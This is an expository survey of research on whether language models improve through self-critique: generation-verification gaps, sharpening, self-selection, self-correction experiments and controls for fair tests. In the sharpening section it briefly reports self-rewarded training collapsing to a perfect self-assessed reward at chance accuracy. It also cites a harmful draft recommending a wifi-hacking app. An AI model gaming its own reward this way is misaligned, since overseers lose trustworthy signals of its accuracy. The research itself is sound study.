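A model can have all the knowledge a problem requires and still fail to solve it, because it has to search for the answer. Take a small logic puzzle in which x, y and z can each be true or false, and all three of these conditions must hold:

- x or y
- not x, or z
- not y, or not z

Suppose someone proposes that x is true, y is false and z is true. Checking each of the three conditions once shows that this assignment works. Finding a solution from scratch could mean trying most of the eight possible assignments, because the only other one that works is x false, y true and z false. Each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, so 30 variables allow more than a billion, but checking one assignment still takes a single pass through the conditions.

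This kind of puzzle, with two parts to each condition, can be solved without trying every assignment. When each condition has three parts, nobody knows a method that is fast on every puzzle, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, anyone who can check answers can also produce one by proposing candidates and testing each, so the two tasks differ in how much work the search takes.

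Search is also harder for language models because they write from left to right. A model that begins its answer with "x is true" may have set x before working out what this means for y and z. When it writes a critique, the whole assignment is already in the prompt.

Checking a date can be as hard as recalling it. A model that doesn't know when diplomats signed the Peace of Westphalia might guess 1652. Nothing about that year looks wrong, and the obvious way to catch the error is to know the correct year, 1648, which the model doesn't know.

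*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls the first kind of difference between checking and producing "computational" and the second "factual". It adds a third, "aesthetic" kind, since people can recognise great prose without being able to write it. The three need separate treatment because an easy check exists for the first, may exist for the second, and is hard even to define for the third.

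### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made the idea measurable. Their generation-verification gap is how much better a model's answers become, on average, when a judge's opinion selects them. Write f(y|x) for the probability that model f gives answer y to question x, and J(f) for the average quality of its answers. A judge g gives each answer a weight w(x, y), for instance 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Selection produces a new distribution of answers,

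f_w(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) · w(x, y),

and the gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f).

For self-feedback, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and as a judge it accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. That makes 32 right answers out of 50 accepted, or 64%, and a gap of 24 points. In general, with accuracy a, acceptance rate t for right answers and s for wrong ones,

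gap = a(1 − a)(t − s) / (at + (1 − a)s).

The gap is positive only if t is greater than s. A model gains nothing if it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, whether that rate is 90% or 10%.

The definition applies this selection to each question separately. A judge that can only tell easy questions from hard ones will accept more right answers than wrong ones overall, because right answers are more common on easy questions. But it can't pick the better of two answers to the same question, so it has no gap by this definition.

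A gap also doesn't guarantee a good revision. The model in the example could reach 64% by answering repeatedly until it accepts an answer, which would take two attempts on average. In a loop of critique and revision, it has to write a better answer after rejecting its draft, and the gap doesn't measure whether it can.

A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also defined a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. In the example, the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

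### Gaps in mathematics

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers to each question and one judgement of each answer. On two sets of maths problems, the smallest models had no gap under nearly every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems.

Larger models had gaps, but they were much smaller than in the example. Song and colleagues tried three kinds of check on Qwen-2 72B: the probability it gave to the word "Correct", a yes-or-no verdict after some reasoning, and a score out of ten after some reasoning. Each raised accuracy by between 2.1 and 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it by 3.7 points, so the checks caught somewhat different errors.

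When models scored answers out of ten, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining. It could have shrunk instead, because a larger model is a better judge but also makes subtler mistakes. When Song and colleagues paired different models, a larger judge increased the gap and a larger writer reduced it. In self-feedback the same model writes and judges, so the two effects oppose each other, and on maths the improvement in judging seems to be the larger one.

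An easy check also helps only a model that can do it well. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from checking, although checking a sudoku in theory takes far less work than solving one. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining data included examples of people checking maths but not sudokus.

### Recognising a fact before being able to recall it

Results on trivia seemed to confirm that checking doesn't help with facts. Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point for every size of Qwen-2 on questions that people had typed into Google, even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. They concluded that a model either has the relevant fact or doesn't.

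Davidson and colleagues showed that this is too simple. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a nonexistent disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them, without including any questions. The models learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they learned to produce the right one. With enough training, most of them could do both.

When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, recall fell sharply, while recognition declined slowly and then levelled off. So a model may be unable to produce 1648 but still recognize it as more familiar than 1652.

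Current models show the same pattern with real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right about half the time. When asked to check proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. By the formula above, these figures would give 87% accuracy among accepted answers, a gap of 37 points. The gap is probably smaller when a model checks its own answers, because Davidson and colleagues made up the incorrect scores, and a model's own mistakes are likely to look more plausible to it.

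These results don't necessarily contradict the ones for trivia. Davidson and colleagues found a gap only for facts that models had seen often enough to recognise but not often enough to recall. The models could neither recognise nor recall lottery numbers from long ago, and they could do both for recent share prices. A set of trivia questions may contain few facts that models can recognise but not recall.

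When checking answers, models can accept a wrong one that they would not produce themselves. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models produced only the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old. Such a model would approve a draft that still contained the old fact.

### Sharpening

A model that judges answers better than it writes them can improve its first answers by training on its own judgements. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this sharpening. It makes the model more likely to give the answers it already rates highly, but adds no new facts.

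One theory uses the simplest possible rating for an answer, which is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. Finding the answer with the highest rating still requires a search. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, two continuations are equally likely, and after B, there is only one. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely option at each step, picks A and produces an answer with a total probability of 30%, although the answer that starts with B has 40%. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can take impractically long in the worst case.

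One way to sharpen a model is to sample many answers to each question, keep the most highly rated, and train on those. Another is reinforcement learning with the rating as the reward. If the rating is the logarithm of the answer's probability, the ideal result of this training is

π_new(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β),

where π is the original model and a smaller β, as in DPO, lets training move further from it. For a question with three possible answers, this gives:

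| Answer | Before training | After, with β = 1 | After, with β = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65.8% | 86.6% |
| B | 30% | 23.7% | 11.2% |
| C | 20% | 10.5% | 2.2% |

The model improves a great deal if A is right, but if B is right, its accuracy falls from 30% to 11% and it becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues prove that sharpening works under certain assumptions. The main one, coverage, is that the original model already produces its top-rated answer reasonably often. They measure coverage by the average of 1/π(y\*|x), where π(y\*|x) is the model's probability of giving the top-rated answer y\* to prompt x. If the model gives that answer 1% of the time, it needs about 100 samples to produce it once. No method that only samples and rates answers can avoid needing this many samples in general, though reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual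 answers sometimes can. The model must also be flexible enough to represent the sharpened distribution.

These guarantees are about reaching the top-rated answer. They don't show that this answer is good, which is a separate assumption. Huang and colleagues tested that assumption with seven models on six tasks and found that picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat greedy decoding. The assumption is therefore reasonable for many tasks, but the theory can't show when it holds. The theory also doesn't cover written critiques, which may be more or less accurate than the model's probabilities.

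When the assumption fails, training makes the model worse, as in the table. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds this for a range of methods in which models reward themselves. These methods help if the model's confidence matches its correctness, and otherwise they reinforce its errors. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports the extreme case. When training covered more than a certain number of problems, the model converged on the same answer to all of them. Its self-assessed reward was perfect, but its accuracy was no better than chance. Models that began with enough confidence in their answers never collapsed like this.

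A weak starting model is a problem in theory too. According to *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), one round of self-rewarded training on a weak enough model has a substantial chance of producing a model that reliably gives poor answers, though further rounds make the result depend less on the starting model.

In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the gap on GSM8K shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of all sizes. The models' typical answers improved, but the models became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Some rare correct answers had apparently disappeared, as answer C nearly does in the table.

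### Models choosing among their own answers

The best-known evidence against a general gap comes from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. They sampled several answers to each question from a model, then showed it the answers and asked it to pick the best one. They compared the accuracy of its choices with that of answers picked at random from the same set. Here are some of their results, with random picks before the arrow and the model's choices after it:

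| Model | GSM8K (maths) | TriviaQA (trivia) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 9.2% → 8.6% | 37.1% → 20.2% | 30.5% → 25.8% |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 42.5% → 36.6% | 47.8% → 46.2% | 48.6% → 49.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 77.7% → 78.8% | 64.2% → 65.3% | 36.8% → 37.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3% → 76.4% | 67.1% → 69.2% | 65.7% → 66.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6% → 94.3% | 79.9% → 80.1% | 77.4% → 79.1% |

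The study tested 14 models on these tasks and on a test of following instructions. In all but two cases, the model's choices were not significantly better than random. Adding more examples to the prompt did not reliably help, and neither did asking the model to reason first. Both exceptions were on trivia, even though the simple version of the theory predicts no gap there.

This is strong evidence against a large gap in these models, but weaker evidence against a small one. Jiang and colleagues started from the hypothesis "no better than random" and tested whether the data ruled it out. A real gain of one point would usually be too small to do that, so it would count as support for the hypothesis. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the base version of Llama-3 70B gained in all 11 of their tests, usually by about a point. These gains are similar to those Song and colleagues measured, or slightly smaller.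 Choosing can also help only when a model's answers to a question differ, and Jiang and colleagues sampled only highly probable answers, which limited the room for improvement.

They then made the wrong answers easier to reject. On trivia questions, they replaced each wrong answer with the right answer to a different question, so a question about a person might come with the name of a city. On maths problems, they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100. The models now chose much better, and on trivia they did far better than random picks. So the models understood the task and could reject implausible answers. Their own mistakes were harder to reject because they were plausible, at least to the model that had made them.

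How a model is trained may also matter. Two older models, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, learned in pretraining to fill in missing text instead of only continuing it. Their choices beat random ones by 4 to 6 points on trivia and misconceptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction favours writing over judging, but this is a guess because the Flan models also had different training data.

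These models are now old, but selection is still a bottleneck for much stronger systems. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a test of work at a computer's command line. For 98.9% of the tasks, at least one attempt succeeded. Their method, in which a separate model chose among attempts, solved 86.5%.

### Questions that are hard to answer are hard to critique

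Self-feedback would be most useful on the questions where a model is unsure, but Luo and colleagues found that critiques are least accurate there. They measured certainty by sampling many answers to a question and counting how often the two most common ones appeared:

certainty = log(n₁/n₂).

If 40 answers out of 64 agree and the next most common answer appears 10 times, the ratio of the two counts is 4, and its base-2 logarithm gives a certainty of 2, while a tie gives zero. The razor problem, where the right answer was almost as common as the most common wrong one, had a certainty of only 0.11. PaLM 2 happened to criticise that draft correctly, but across many questions its critiques were more accurate when certainty was higher.

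Larger versions of PaLM 2 were better at judging their own answers to maths problems, but on questions about popular misconceptions, every version's judgments were about as accurate as guessing. Luo and colleagues suggest that maths errors are often slips, which the model can catch by checking, while a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it when it checks.

Critiques can still help on uncertain questions, even though their accuracy there is low. Luo and colleagues also had models discard the answers they judged wrong before taking a majority vote, but only on questions where certainty was low. PaLM 2's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 91.3% to 92.7%, and GPT-4's from 95.8% to 96.2%. Even a slightly informative critique can change the result of a nearly tied vote, but it is unlikely to overturn a clear majority.

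In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied difficulty in more detail by having 15 models answer about 4,400 questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge their own and one another's answers. They called a question hard if few of the models answered it correctly. On harder questions, judges rejected more of the right answers, but their success at catching wrong ones showed no consistent trend. That success depended instead on which model had made the mistake, and judges found weak models' mistakes much easier to spot than those of strong models.

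Being better at answering questions helped a model judge answers, but how much depended on the question's difficulty. On questions of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with the model's ability to answer. On easy questions, greater ability barely helped, and on the hardest ones it helped only up to a point.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at why judges reject right answers, and found that some make a mistake while solving the problem themselves. Checking loses much of its advantage over answering when the judge has to solve the problem too. In the logic puzzle, an assignment is easy to test without solving the puzzle, but many maths problems have no such test. A judge that works through one of these problems again is producing a second answer, and will tend to fail on the same problems as the writer.

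In principle, a model can learn to check answers without getting much better at producing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers models that score an answer by how much training has raised its probability. It proves that such a model can learn to score right answers above wrong ones while its chance of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that chance started at one in a billion, doubling it would make no practical difference.

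Learning to check answers often helps a model produce them too. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* trained three models only to check their own maths solutions and compared them with copies trained to write solutions. Averaged across six tests, the models trained to check solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, while the copies trained to write solutions solved 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%.

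For some tasks, checking an answer is harder than producing one. Drawing two networks with different structures is easy, for example by giving one of them an extra link, but telling whether two large, complicated networks have the same structure can be hard. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses this example to argue that producing an answer gets easier as the number of right answers grows. A writer needs only one right answer, while a judge may have to decide borderline cases.

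### Style and values

Most requests for writing have a huge number of acceptable answers, so by that argument producing one should be fairly easy. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, however, argues that creative work widens the gap in difficulty between writing and judging, because it is harder to find something both good and original. This is plausible for an outstanding poem, but less so for a polite email. The argument is also informal and assumes that the judge can recognise good work.

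Another objection is that the quality of writing is a property of the whole text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that, for this reason, checking an answer while a model is still writing it can help with code but not with creative writing. Critiquing a finished draft mostly avoids this problem, since the critic can read the whole text.

Some feedback on style is easy to check. A model can check a sentence for missing concepts, and anyone can count words. People can also split a vague standard into several more specific ones. When Kwok and colleagues had a model compare pairs of attempts at computer tasks, it picked the successful attempt in 75% to 76% of pairs using any single criterion, and in 78% with three combined.

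But someone has to write the criteria. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that writing criteria, unlike applying them, is producing rather than judging, so a model that writes its own may leave some out without noticing. In *Self-Refine*, people chose the ten qualities by which the model scored its replies, and in Constitutional AI they wrote the principles. The model's task was easier partly because people had already done the hard part, which was deciding what to check.

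Without a clear standard, models show little preference for their own revisions. Jiang and colleagues repeated five of the *Self-Refine* tasks and asked the models to choose between earlier and later versions. The models preferred the later version 59% of the time for reviews rewritten to have the opposite sentiment, 52% for conversation and 47% for acronyms. Sentences that had to include certain concepts often just got longer with each revision. If recognising a better version were much easier than writing one, the preferences should have been stronger.

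The asymmetry explains even less about values. Young argues that sharpening accounts for self-improvement on tasks with a checkable answer, and offers the latent value hypothesis for values, where no such answer exists. Search is probably not the difficulty either, because the model that recommended an app for hacking a neighbour's wifi could write a harmless reply as soon as someone asked for one. The draft was harmful because the goal was to be helpful, and the later prompt changed that goal.

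## Gains that come from the second prompt or from extra computation

A revision can be better than the draft even if the model found nothing wrong with the draft. In the wifi example, the request for a harmless answer may have been enough to produce the better answer without the critique. Sceptics of self-feedback think many reported gains arise this way. The experimenter may have told the model which answers to change, the second prompt may have contained a requirement missing from the first, or the model may just have had more attempts.

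### Stopping when the answer is right

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues repeated earlier experiments in which self-correction guided by oracle labels had raised accuracy a lot. They ran up to two rounds of self-correction, with and without the labels, on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (five-option multiple-choice questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

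| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds with labels | One round without labels | Two rounds without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
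| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

All six scores rose with labels, but were below their starting values after two rounds without them. Some of the differences are small, and GPT-4 answered only 100 or 200 questions per test, but chance is unlikely to explain the pattern.

One of GPT-3.5's answers shows how accuracy can fall without labels. In one math problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5, so 30 days of yogurt cost $75. GPT-3.5 got this right at first, but when told to find problems with its answer, it marked the daily cost of $2.50 as an error and changed the total to $37.50. An oracle label would have ended the loop at the first answer because it was correct.

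Huang and colleagues also showed that accuracy can improve with little skill when labels identify which answers are wrong. On CommonSenseQA, they replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the options not yet tried. Two guesses correct half of the wrong answers on average, which would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4 from 82.0% to 91.0%. GPT-3.5's own revisions did slightly better than guessing, and GPT-4's did considerably worse. After four rounds, guessing scores 100%. Guessing has the advantage of never repeating a rejected option, but it doesn't involve finding faults in an answer.

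Huang and colleagues tried several feedback prompts, and also tested Llama-2, but self-correction lowered accuracy on reasoning. A better prompt might have changed the results. However, they add that searching for a prompt that works on a particular test also brings in outside information, because the searcher needs the right answers to know which prompt works. The same search could improve the first prompt, which might make the second one unnecessary.

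These experiments sampled answers at random, so a model's first answer was not necessarily its best. The explanation offered for the failures therefore overstates the case when it claims that a well-trained model with a good prompt should already give its best answer, and that a further prompt can only distract it. The results show that these models did not improve their answers by reviewing them, but better answers may still have been possible.

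Two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, relied on correct-answer labels in some of their experiments. According to Kamoi and colleagues, RCI used the labels to avoid revising answers that were already correct, and Reflexion's feedback on HotpotQA was whether the answer matched the correct one. Relying on labels is less of a problem in programming, where a user may have tests that show whether a program works.

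### Requirements missing from the first prompt

In *Self-Refine*, self-feedback tripled the share of concepts that GPT-4 included in its writing. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt did not clearly require the text to include every concept. The model was asked to look for missing concepts only at the feedback stage.

Huang and colleagues added to the first prompt an instruction to write a paragraph including "*ALL*" of the concepts. GPT-3.5's first answers then covered 81.8% of them, far more than Madaan and colleagues had reported even after self-correction. Applying the original feedback loop to these drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

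This result supports one part of the instruction-following account and undermines another. The model did follow the instruction, and did so better when it came at the start, but a person had written it. A model that includes every concept because it was told to is following a better instruction, not criticising its own work. A self-critique has to add something that the user's instructions did not already contain. The original loop added a little, because the model had to work out which concepts were missing from its draft. Once the first prompt was clear, though, looking for missing concepts did more harm than good.

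Kamoi and colleagues found a worse problem in the conversation task, which had shown the largest gain for GPT-4 in *Self-Refine*. The prompt for the first reply listed the traits it should have, including "not interesting" and "not very engaging". In the feedback step, the model then scored the reply on how interesting and engaging it was. In the task of rewriting reviews to be negative, some of the worked examples for the draft turned a review positive or neutral, while all those for the revision turned it negative. Some of the improvement in both tasks must come from undoing the effects of flawed first prompts.

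To rule out such gains, Kamoi and colleagues say that a self-correction experiment should start from the "best-possible initial responses", meaning that the model writes its draft with all the information and tools that the later steps can use. They call a comparison unfair without this condition.

A fair test of self-correction gives the model the same instructions for its first draft as for its revision, along with any tools it could already use. Constitutional AI doesn't meet this standard, because it asks the model for a harmless answer only after the draft. This hardly matters if the aim is to produce good training data, but it matters if someone cites the results as evidence that models can find their own faults. Searching the web only when checking a draft is also unfair, since the system could have searched before writing. Running a program to find its errors is fair, because the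 model has to write the program before it can be run.

After reviewing work published up to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown prompted models correcting themselves under fair conditions on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking is unusually easy. If a model has to name politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. To check an answer in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, it only has to calculate the total. They also found that self-correction works when reliable external feedback is available, or when developers have trained the model for it, often on more than 100,000 examples.

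The survey makes a convincing case that the early evidence was weak. It tells us less about what models can do, because the early experiments were unfair and a fair one could still find gains.

### Telling a model to avoid stereotypes

In research on bias, "intrinsic self-correction" can mean little more than an extra instruction. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Moral Self-correction An Innate Capability of Large Language Models?*, asked Mistral 7B questions such as which of two people, a roommate or a person with a mental illness, has trouble keeping a job. The accompanying passages never gave enough information to tell, so the right answer was always that the question couldn't be answered. For intrinsic correction, they added a request to make sure the answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes.

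After five rounds, the share of unbiased answers rose from 58.6% to 87.0% on questions about age, from 69.4% to 88.1% on disability and from 78.9% to 91.8% on gender identity. On another test, a similar instruction roughly halved the toxicity of the model's text, from 0.070 to 0.036. But in the first round, the instruction was part of the question, and there was no draft to correct. The gains show that Mistral gives less biased answers when asked to. A model that replied "cannot answer" to everything would have scored 100%, so the instruction may have made the model more cautious without making it any better at recognising bias.

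Qi and colleagues tested this recognition directly. They showed the model two of its own texts from the same series of revisions and asked it which was less toxic. For four of the six correction methods, the model picked the less toxic text less often than it had succeeded in making its text less toxic. It could apparently improve its text without reliably identifying the better version, as sceptics would expect. The improvement was also fragile. When the researchers added weak evidence pointing towards one group, scores fell in all 36 combinations of bias and method, and in nearly 45% of them the model did worse than it had with no correction.

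They conclude that moral self-correction is not an ability that models acquire in pretraining, but one small model is limited evidence for such a broad claim. On the stereotype questions, they also tested recognition by asking which group people generally stereotype, and a model could fail this test and still recognize that a particular reply was unfair. In Constitutional AI, a pretrained model's choices between answers were good enough to train a less harmful assistant, so at least some pretrained models can make such distinctions.

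### Standards that people discover by reading a draft

It can seem unreasonable to expect the first prompt to contain every requirement, because people often don't know what they want until they see a draft. Someone who asks for a wedding speech may realise only on reading it that the story about the stag night will embarrass the bride's parents. Asking for a version without the story is a good use of feedback, and it might still have been needed after a more careful first prompt.

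This is a good defence of revising, but it doesn't show who found the fault. The feedback is external if the person reads the draft and notices the story, but the model has criticised its own work if it notices the story without being told what to look for. If the user would write "be tactful" in the second prompt whatever the draft contained, they could have put those words in the first prompt.

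Kamoi and colleagues list tasks that suit correction with external information, including some where a draft helps the model get information that would have been hard to get beforehand, for example by suggesting what to search for. A draft could help a model discover a standard in the same way.

An experiment could separate the value of knowing a requirement from the value of having a draft to work on. Researchers would have the model criticise and revise a draft, then restate the critique as a general requirement and give it to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the draft. If the new answer was as good as the revision, the draft would have been useful only for discovering the requirement. The model would still have discovered the requirement itself, unless it was already in the feedback prompt.

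### Revising one answer or writing several

Critiquing and revising an answer takes more computation than answering once, but a model can also use extra computation without criticising anything, by answering several times and taking the majority answer. Suppose it gets a particular yes-or-no question right 60% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the majority of three attempts is right 65% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 73% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong, but it raises overall accuracy on most tests.

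Huang and colleagues tested debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Debate beat a single answer but did worse than a majority vote over the same number of independent responses, so the copies' criticism of one another gave no benefit beyond what voting provides.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, matched the cost more exactly by counting every token that a method generated, including its critiques, and comparing it with majority voting at that cost. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5, and each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. These are the results for Self-Refine with three rounds of critique and revision:

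| Model size and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Voting at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Self-Refine used about five or six times as many tokens as a single answer, and in five of the six cases it ended with exactly the same accuracy. Across all the methods Mirzaei tested, including debate and Reflexion, none of 36 comparisons showed a reliable advantage over voting, and 10 showed a reliable disadvantage. With 150 questions, the tests could usually detect only differences of about five points or more, so they may have missed small advantages or disadvantages. Counting only generated tokens also understates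 the computation that self-feedback uses, because a model that revises has to read its earlier text again.

Another of Mirzaei's tests compared two ways of choosing a final answer from the same eight solutions written by a model. Either the model picked the solution it judged best, or the most common answer was chosen by voting. On MATH-500, voting scored 69.3% with the three-billion-parameter model, while the model's own choice scored 52.0%. With the seven-billion-parameter model, the scores were 72.7% and 71.3%, a gap that could be chance. Larger models may therefore lose nothing by choosing among their own answers, but Self-Refine was still clearly behind voting at seven billion parameters.

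These are small models, but stronger ones show a similar pattern. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition mathematics and programming. Independent solutions, combined by voting or by running tests, beat the same number of successive revisions. On mathematics, the prompt "Please re-answer." worked better than one that asked the model to find problems and fix them. On programming, the two prompts did about equally well, so asking for a critique didn't help in either area.

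Gu and colleagues think that revision does worse mainly because a model that can see its previous answer explores fewer alternatives. Successive solutions were generally more alike than independent ones. In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer, 147 instead of 735, in its seventh and eighth solutions, with almost the same reasoning. Longer prompts did not cause the difference, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not lower Gemini's accuracy.

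However, the models also thought for much less time when they could see an earlier solution. Revision therefore used less computation for the same number of solutions, so the comparison probably makes it look worse than it is per token. When the researchers gave the models the errors from every test, including tests that are normally hidden, revision caught up with independent sampling for two of three models. The models could make good use of a second attempt if they had reliable information about what was wrong with the first.

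Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, measured computation in arithmetic operations and tried to combine the two approaches. Their method revises a solution until the model reproduces it word for word, then starts a new one, and takes a vote at the end. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it matched majority voting on three of five mathematics tests and did worse on the other two. Revising the original solutions added at most 2.5 points, while starting new ones added between 3 and 6. An explicit critique step lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 1.5 points. But the method needed 41% to 61% as many sequential steps as voting, because the model can check repeated text in parallel, so a user would get the answer sooner.

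Whether revision was worthwhile depended largely on how many answers it repaired and how many it broke. Bilal and colleagues subtracted the broken answers from the repaired ones and divided by the total number of revisions. The result had a correlation of 0.76 with how well their method did against voting. When revision broke more answers than it repaired, voting was ahead by 8.7 points on average.

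In two tests with Gemma 4, their method beat voting by 7.0 and 14.5 points because it fixed the answers' formatting, not because it improved the reasoning. Only 37% to 41% of the first solutions put the final answer in the box that the grading program looked for, compared with 98% to 100% of the revisions. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures could easily have concluded that Gemma was good at finding its mathematical errors.

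In some studies, revision is a better use of computation than voting. *PAG* (2025) introduces the training method that collapsed when Pan and colleagues used majority answers in place of correct ones. A small Qwen model trained with the original version wrote eight solutions to each MATH500 problem and revised each one once. It did better than a majority vote that used four times as much computation. This result fits the evidence that direct training improves critique.

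*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that successive answers beat independent ones when both use the same model and equal computation. Its best method gives more weight to answers the model was more certain of. This weighting also improved votes among independent answers by 0.5 to 3.4 points, so part of the method's advantage over a simple majority vote comes from the weights. But the weighting helped successive answers more, so it may not explain the whole advantage.

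### Separating the content of feedback from its form

Even when the amount of computation is the same, feedback could help because of its length or layout. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) describes a control similar to a medical placebo, which keeps the form of the prompt but either removes the information about the error or takes it from a different task.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used a placebo to test how small programming models repair their code. The test covered 290 cases in which a model had already failed a problem eight times. The model then got four more attempts under each of several conditions:

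| What the model saw besides the problem | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it started afresh | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic remarks laid out like feedback | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from running the tests | 26 |

Seeing the failed program made the models much less likely to succeed. Adding facts from the tests offset this, but only brought their success rate back to that of a fresh attempt. The generic remarks did little, so the content of the feedback mattered and not just its layout. However, the difference between test facts and generic remarks did not hold up in a small additional sample, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The useful feedback came from running the program, so a model's own critique would have to be about as informative as real test results just to match a fresh attempt.

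### What a fair test needs

An experiment on whether a model benefits from its own criticism would need these controls:

- **No oracle labels.** The right answers should not decide when the loop stops, which drafts the model revises or which feedback prompt the researchers keep. They can be used for scoring at the end.
- **A complete first prompt.** It should include every requirement in the feedback prompt, along with the required format, and the researchers should put as much work into it as into the later prompts.
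- **A second attempt without a critique.** Some drafts should get only a request to answer again, with the draft still visible. This measures what a second prompt achieves by itself.
- **A placebo critique.** The model should also revise drafts using critiques written for other drafts. If these work as well, the content of the critique isn't what helps.
- **Equal computation.** The alternative should be several independent answers at the same total cost, including the cost of reading and writing critiques. For essays, where a vote is impossible, a judge can choose among the drafts, and the same judge should score the revisions.
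- **A count of what changed.** Researchers should report repair and harm rates, and how often the model revised at all. In Mirzaei's experiments, the smallest model told Reflexion that every one of its answers was correct, so it never revised anything. It still scored slightly better than a single ordinary answer on GSM8K, and without this count the gain could have passed for a benefit of reflection.

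## Missed faults, invented faults and unused feedback

Repair and harm rates show whether a loop of critique and revision works, but not where it fails. The critique can miss a fault in the draft, or it can object to something that was right. Even a correct critique is wasted if the revision doesn't use it. These failures need different remedies. For example, a model prompted to look harder for faults may find more real ones but also invent more.

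### Faults that models miss in their own text

According to the instruction-following account, a model's draft is text in the prompt like any other, so its faults should be no harder to find than those in someone else's writing. Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, tested something close to this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same wrong statement in one of two places. In one condition, the statement was in the user's message (a question about 1 + 1, then the claim that the answer is 3), and the model replied to it. In the other, it was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there.

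Suppose the model reaches the right answer in a share p of cases when the error is in the user's message, and in a share q when it is in the model's own reply. Then

blind spot = 1 − q/p.

A model that recovers equally often in both cases has a blind spot of 0. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on errors ranging from trivial slips to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

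The models did not write the error in either case, so this result does not refute the premise that authorship makes no difference. Only the error's position changed, which also affects what the model has to do next. A model that receives a finished message starts a new reply and can comment on what it has read, but a model halfway through its own reply has no such occasion to stop and check. Tsui could not separate the two effects and claims only that the conversational role matters, not authorship.

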